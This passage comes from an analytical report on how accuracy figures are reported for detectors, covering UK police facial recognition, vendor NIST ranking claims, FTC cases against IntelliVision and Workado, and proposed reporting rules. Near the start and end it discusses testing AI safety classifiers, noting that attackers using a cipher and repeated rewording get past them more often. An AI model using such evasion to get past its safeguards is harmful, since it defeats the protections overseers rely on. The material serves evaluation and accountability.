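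The 89% also depends on the supplier's decision to write equal numbers of each type of request. If nine in ten real harmful requests were plain and the rest were divided equally among the other types, the classifier would flag about 98% of them. A determined attacker would use the cipher and keep rewording, so the 72% and the 39% are better measures of protection against that person. The 60 dropped requests make little difference to the true positive rate, which would have been 86.4% if the classifier had missed all of them and 89.3% if it had caught them all.

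A buyer can also see that lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 would catch about 60 more harmful requests a month and flag about 250,000 more harmless ones.

### What existing documents ask for

Four documents already cover parts of this list, and they differ in legal force.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a voluntary standard called STREAM. Its first version has 28 criteria, and a report can get full, half or no credit for each. The information has to be in the report itself, so citing another paper gets no credit. STREAM covers only question-and-task tests of chemical and biological abilities, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be easy to extend to cybersecurity. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) has since compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard.

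NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models, is also voluntary and still a draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments from January to March 2026, and in early December it had still not listed a final version. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims that don't generalise too far. The researchers at Princeton welcomed the draft but wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement instead of one setting among many.

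The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has been final since July 2025. Developers can comply with the AI Act by signing it or in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models, and its chairs expected it to bind about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has developers describe how they ran and scored their tests and how the scores vary between versions and settings. Developers send this report to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The public may therefore see much less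 of it.

The AI Act's accuracy rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of face recognition, are binding law but do not apply yet. Article 15(3), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.3*, requires suppliers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Article 13, reproduced in full in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, also requires them to include, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

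In the table, "general" means that a broad duty could cover the point without naming it.

| Requirement | STREAM, version 1 | NIST AI 800-2, draft | EU code of practice | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Event and denominator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: names the metric |
| 2. Threshold or judge's rule, fixed in advance | Yes | Partly: scoring settings | Partly: scoring method | No |
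| 3. Both error rates | No | No | No | General: "relevant" metrics |
| 4. Several settings | Yes | Partly: sensitivity checks | Yes | No |
| 5. Base rate and precision | No | General: qualified claims | General: validity outside the test | General: expected accuracy |
| 6. Population and worst result | Partly: sample question | Partly: worst case is an emerging practice | General: validity outside the test | Partly: groups of people |
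| 7. Attempts and effort | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. Missing cases | Partly: dropped questions | Partly: results for each question | General: reproducible tests | No |
| 9. Sample sizes and intervals | Yes | Yes | General: sound methods | No |
| 10. Tested and deployed settings | Partly: versions | Partly: versions | Yes, with updates | Partly: planned changes |

On its own, Article 15(3) would let a supplier declare 99% accuracy for a detector that flags nothing. The article also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which should rule that out, but suppliers don't have to report a false positive rate, so a regulator might have to decide what is appropriate without one.

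None of the four documents specifically requires both error rates or a base rate, the two items that most changed the meaning of the figures for police cameras and safety classifiers. This is because STREAM and the NIST draft are mainly about capability tests, where these two items matter least. The international network's guidance has the same focus and leaves out tests of safeguards and refusals, which it may cover later. NIST's next draft, open for comment until February 2027, is about uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's performance. For now, a company reporting on a safety classifier would do better to start from the biometric standards, which were written for detectors.

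## Does publishing the full figures stop misleading claims?

Publishing the full figures makes misleading claims easier to disprove, but it doesn't stop people from making them. The Home Office has bought facial recognition software from Idemia to replace the software that police use to search the Police National Database. In December 2025 it published the National Physical Laboratory's test results for the new software. The laboratory found no errors for any group of volunteers within one range of thresholds. At a lower threshold, Black volunteers had a higher false positive rate than White volunteers, though the difference may have been due to chance. Eleven months later, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the new software as "highly accurate and without bias".

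The claim had lost its qualifiers in stages. In December 2025 the Home Office said that the software could be used "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Within days, a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias", which leaves out the settings. "Without bias" also leaves out "statistically significant". The settings matter because police chiefs choose the threshold. In 2024 they abandoned a higher one within a month because it produced fewer leads.

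### More than a year of unpublished results

The Home Office had evidence of bias in the current software long before the laboratory tested it. Wilding and Boffey report that in the department's own tests in 2022, the software returned seven times as many correct matches as the previous version. It also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied across racial groups.

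Hanson told Parliament in a written answer that the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office between March and October 2024, and that ministers learned of the bias that October. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October. The Home Office published it in December, more than a year after police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again. At about 25,000 searches a month, police would have searched the database some 350,000 times between the reversal and the publication.

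The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only about a week before the public did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointing that it had not been told earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. Hanson told Parliament that the Home Office briefed the regulator before publication. Both accounts can be true, but the briefing came too late to affect the choice of threshold.

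Local officials who oversee the police also complained. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, wrote that people had known of the failures for some time without telling the affected communities or the main organisations involved. They acknowledged there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but put this down to luck. The biometrics commissioner might also have complained, but the government had left the post vacant for just under a year before William Webster took it up in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

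The full figures did help once they were published. The Home Office's summary said only that the software was more likely to return false positives for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Using the full results, Wilding and Boffey could report that at certain settings it returned false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. If the figures had come out in October 2024, critics could have used them while police chiefs were still deciding which threshold to keep.

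### What inspectors found

The Home Office defends the current software mainly by saying that trained people check every match. It asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, which reported in November 2026, to examine this. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s coverage, quotes several of the inspectorate's findings.

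Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but checked too little. In a few cases, officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users searched with blurred photographs or with pictures of several people. The inspectors also found that the software remained more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

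The findings use phrases like "some investigators", so they don't show how often human review fails. But they undermine the assumption, which the laboratory had not tested, that review makes a low threshold safe. Inspectors had to go and look to find out that some officers misunderstood what a match was, because even a complete table of the software's error rates couldn't have revealed it.

In *Facial recognition technology*, an article for the software company CaraComp, Candelario (2026) reports that police did not always log their use of the technology. This weakens the earlier assurance that forces had reported no wrongful arrests, because a force can't trace an arrest to a search that nobody recorded.

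The inspection also produced a new percentage that is hard to interpret. According to Candelario, police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If this counts what the software returned, police must be using a threshold, because almost every search would return candidates without one. The number of errors depends heavily on which threshold they use, and readers cannot tell that from the 74%.

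| If the threshold were | Share of searches for people in the database that would give 74% | Searches a year that would return only strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 74% | about 2,000 |
| 0.70 | 62% | about 36,000 |

These estimates use the laboratory's average error rates, which may not hold for police photographs. Before the brief threshold change in 2024, 56% of searches returned a possible match. A lower threshold could explain the rise to 74%, but so could better photographs or more searches for people who are in the database.

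Data protection audits found similar problems. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, reports that the ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Among other things, the forces needed to improve how they check that systems are accurate and reduce the risk of bias. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) asks every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from who is on a watchlist. It also reports that Essex Police identified possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its live cameras before the auditors arrived.

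### A regulator with the power to stop police

The government announced its plans a week before the inspectorate reported. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a law on police use of face recognition and similar technologies, and an independent body that would take over existing oversight roles and enforce standards. According to the Home Office, law enforcement would have to use technology that has been rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. The new body would help develop a legal code of practice for police. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology.

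The problems with the Police National Database arose from what officials did with the test results. Compulsory independent testing would not have prevented them, because the laboratory did test the software well. The Home Office's announcement doesn't say whether tests must cover the threshold in use, how soon the results must be published, or whether police must tell the regulator when they change a threshold. A rule on any of these points would have made a difference in 2024.

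The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will judge whether a technology works, how national standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. The answers will have to wait for the government's Police Reform Bill.

Meanwhile, the old software is still in use. The Home Office had expected the replacement to be running in 2026, but now says forces can start introducing it in 2027.

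### How to come first in a NIST test

Anyone can look up NIST's face recognition results, so delay can't explain their misleading use. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the part of Idemia that sells face recognition, announced that it was "#1 in most of the tested scenarios" in NIST's test of database searches. These included every kind of mugshot search and matching visa photographs at borders. The announcement gives no error rate, false positive rate, threshold or margin over the nearest competitor. The company says that errors in the border test fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry, which could mean a fall from 1% to under 0.6% or from 0.1% to under 0.06%.

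NIST ranks algorithms separately by type of photograph, database size and measure of error, which allows many companies to rank first in something. Suppose ten equally good developers compete in 20 independent rankings. Each would lead two of them on average, and the chance that a given developer leads at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. NIST's rankings overlap, so this calculation exaggerates the role of luck. Idemia's claim to lead in most scenarios is much stronger than a claim to lead in one, but a buyer needs the error rates to know whether the lead is large enough to matter.

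The company also claims to be "top tier" in fairness, as measured by false positives, and says customers can therefore be confident that they comply with the world's most demanding AI regulations. NIST's test can't establish compliance, which also depends on how a customer uses the software, and the EU's accuracy rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply.

Error rates can differ widely between groups even when overall accuracy is high. According to a Federation of American Scientists article that Candelario cites, the best-performing system as of March 2025 had 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for every one among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. CaraComp's own advertising is no better than Idemia's. The page on which Candelario criticizes police checks also carries a testimonial in which an unnamed customer credits the company's software with "99.5% accuracy", without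 giving a threshold or a false positive rate.

Vendors can do better with the same data. Neurotechnology's page of NIST results lists its miss rates beside those of its best competitor, even for a task on which Neurotechnology misses four times as many matches as that competitor.

### Two American cases

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that advertise accuracy they can't prove. In December 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, which claimed its face recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. According to the commission's complaint, IntelliVision lacked the evidence for either claim. None of the algorithms it had submitted to NIST was among the hundred best as of December 2023, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also advertised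 that it trained its software on millions of faces, but the commission alleged that it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and created variants of them.

The commission made its order final in January 2025. IntelliVision may not misrepresent the accuracy of its software or how well it works for different groups, and it must support any such claim with competent and reliable testing. It must also keep records of the tests, including how many people and images they used.

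In the second case, Workado sold a detector of AI-written text that it advertised as 98% accurate. The commission said that independent tests on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%. If half the test texts came from people and half from AI, tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. But according to the complaint, the underlying model had been trained to classify academic text, and accuracy measured on essays would have been a poor guide to accuracy on blog posts.

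The commission proposed an order in April 2025 and made it final that August. The order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. Workado also had to email customers about the settlement, and must send the commission compliance reports for several years.

Neither company paid a fine, and neither order sets a minimum accuracy or requires the company to publish its false positive rate. But a company that breaks such an order can face financial penalties, which gives it a reason to test before it advertises. Enforcement also depends on the priorities of whoever runs the commission. In December 2025 the commission set aside a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation, though that case was about generating false reviews, not accuracy.

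NIST's public tables did not stop IntelliVision from advertising as it did, but the commission could use them as evidence against the company. In Workado's case, somebody had to run a new test to get evidence.

### Which failures a reporting rule could prevent

Late publication caused much of the harm in the police case, and it is the easiest problem to fix. A rule could require an agency to publish test results within, say, 30 days of using them to change a setting. The deadline should run from the first findings that lead to a decision, because an agency could otherwise delay publication by keeping its report in draft.

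A reporting rule can also stop a summary from dropping the conditions, if it covers press releases, advertisements and answers to Parliament as well as technical reports. If the police threshold was 0.80, the Home Office could have written: "The software found 99.0% of people who were in the database, and wrongly returned somebody in 2.7% of searches for people who were not (9.9% for Black women)." That is barely longer than what it wrote. Somebody would still have to enforce the rule, because the Home Office already had the full results when it wrote "without bias".

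Nobody outside the police had the right to object when the police lowered the threshold. Publishing the figures would have told people about the change but given them no power to delay it. A regulator could require police to submit the expected error rates before such a change and explain why the extra leads are worth the extra false positives. The regulator wouldn't need to choose the threshold. Police have a reasonable case for accepting more false positives in an investigation than at an airport gate, but they should have to make that case to somebody who doesn't benefit from the leads.

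The demand for a single number is harder to deal with. It explains vendors' use of rankings better than it explains the Home Office's summary, which had room for a second figure. Buyers will keep asking which product is best, and no rule can make them read 20 tables. An independent tester can at least give them a better number, as NIST does when it fixes the false match rate and ranks algorithms by how often they miss a true match.

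Finally, a supplier can fill in every line of a report with wrong figures. If Workado had listed a threshold, two error rates and a sample size, all from tests on academic essays, the report would still have misled a customer who wanted to check blog posts. Only an independent test would have shown that the figures didn't hold for blog posts.

### Why AI developers are harder to check

NIST runs every developer's face recognition algorithm on the same images, which the developers don't see in advance. By contrast, the developer of an AI model usually chooses the prompts, the judge, the cut-off and the publication date. Readers could compare the Home Office's "over 99%" with an independent table, but they have no such table for Anthropic's statement that a classifier blocks a reported technique in over 99% of cases.

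METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the speed of its research shows that an outside reviewer can help. But METR depended on Anthropic for the data, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A regulator with a legal right to the data would be in a stronger position.

Outsiders can test public AI models themselves, which they could not do with the police database because only police can search it. Anybody can send a public chatbot 1,000 harmless requests and count the refusals. Measuring how many harmful requests get through is harder, because the operator may suspend the tester's account and only specialists can tell whether some answers are dangerous. Independent tests are therefore likely to give better evidence about false positives than about misses. Evidence about false positives is still useful, because developers' safety scores often leave out unnecessary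 refusals.

AI products also change faster. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after launch. If testers took as long to publish as the Home Office did, their results would apply to a product that was no longer available. A useful rule for AI would require published results at release, and new ones whenever the developer changes a threshold or retrains a classifier.

The Federal Trade Commission's approach could apply to AI developers without a new law, because a company that advertises a 99% block rate is making an accuracy claim, as Workado did. But a developer that publishes no figure has much less to defend, so strict enforcement against bad figures might lead some developers to publish fewer. Requiring developers to publish both error rates would prevent this, but the EU's code of practice doesn't require it. Officials who receive a developer's full report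 under the code could notice that a press release contradicts it, but readers of the press release could not.
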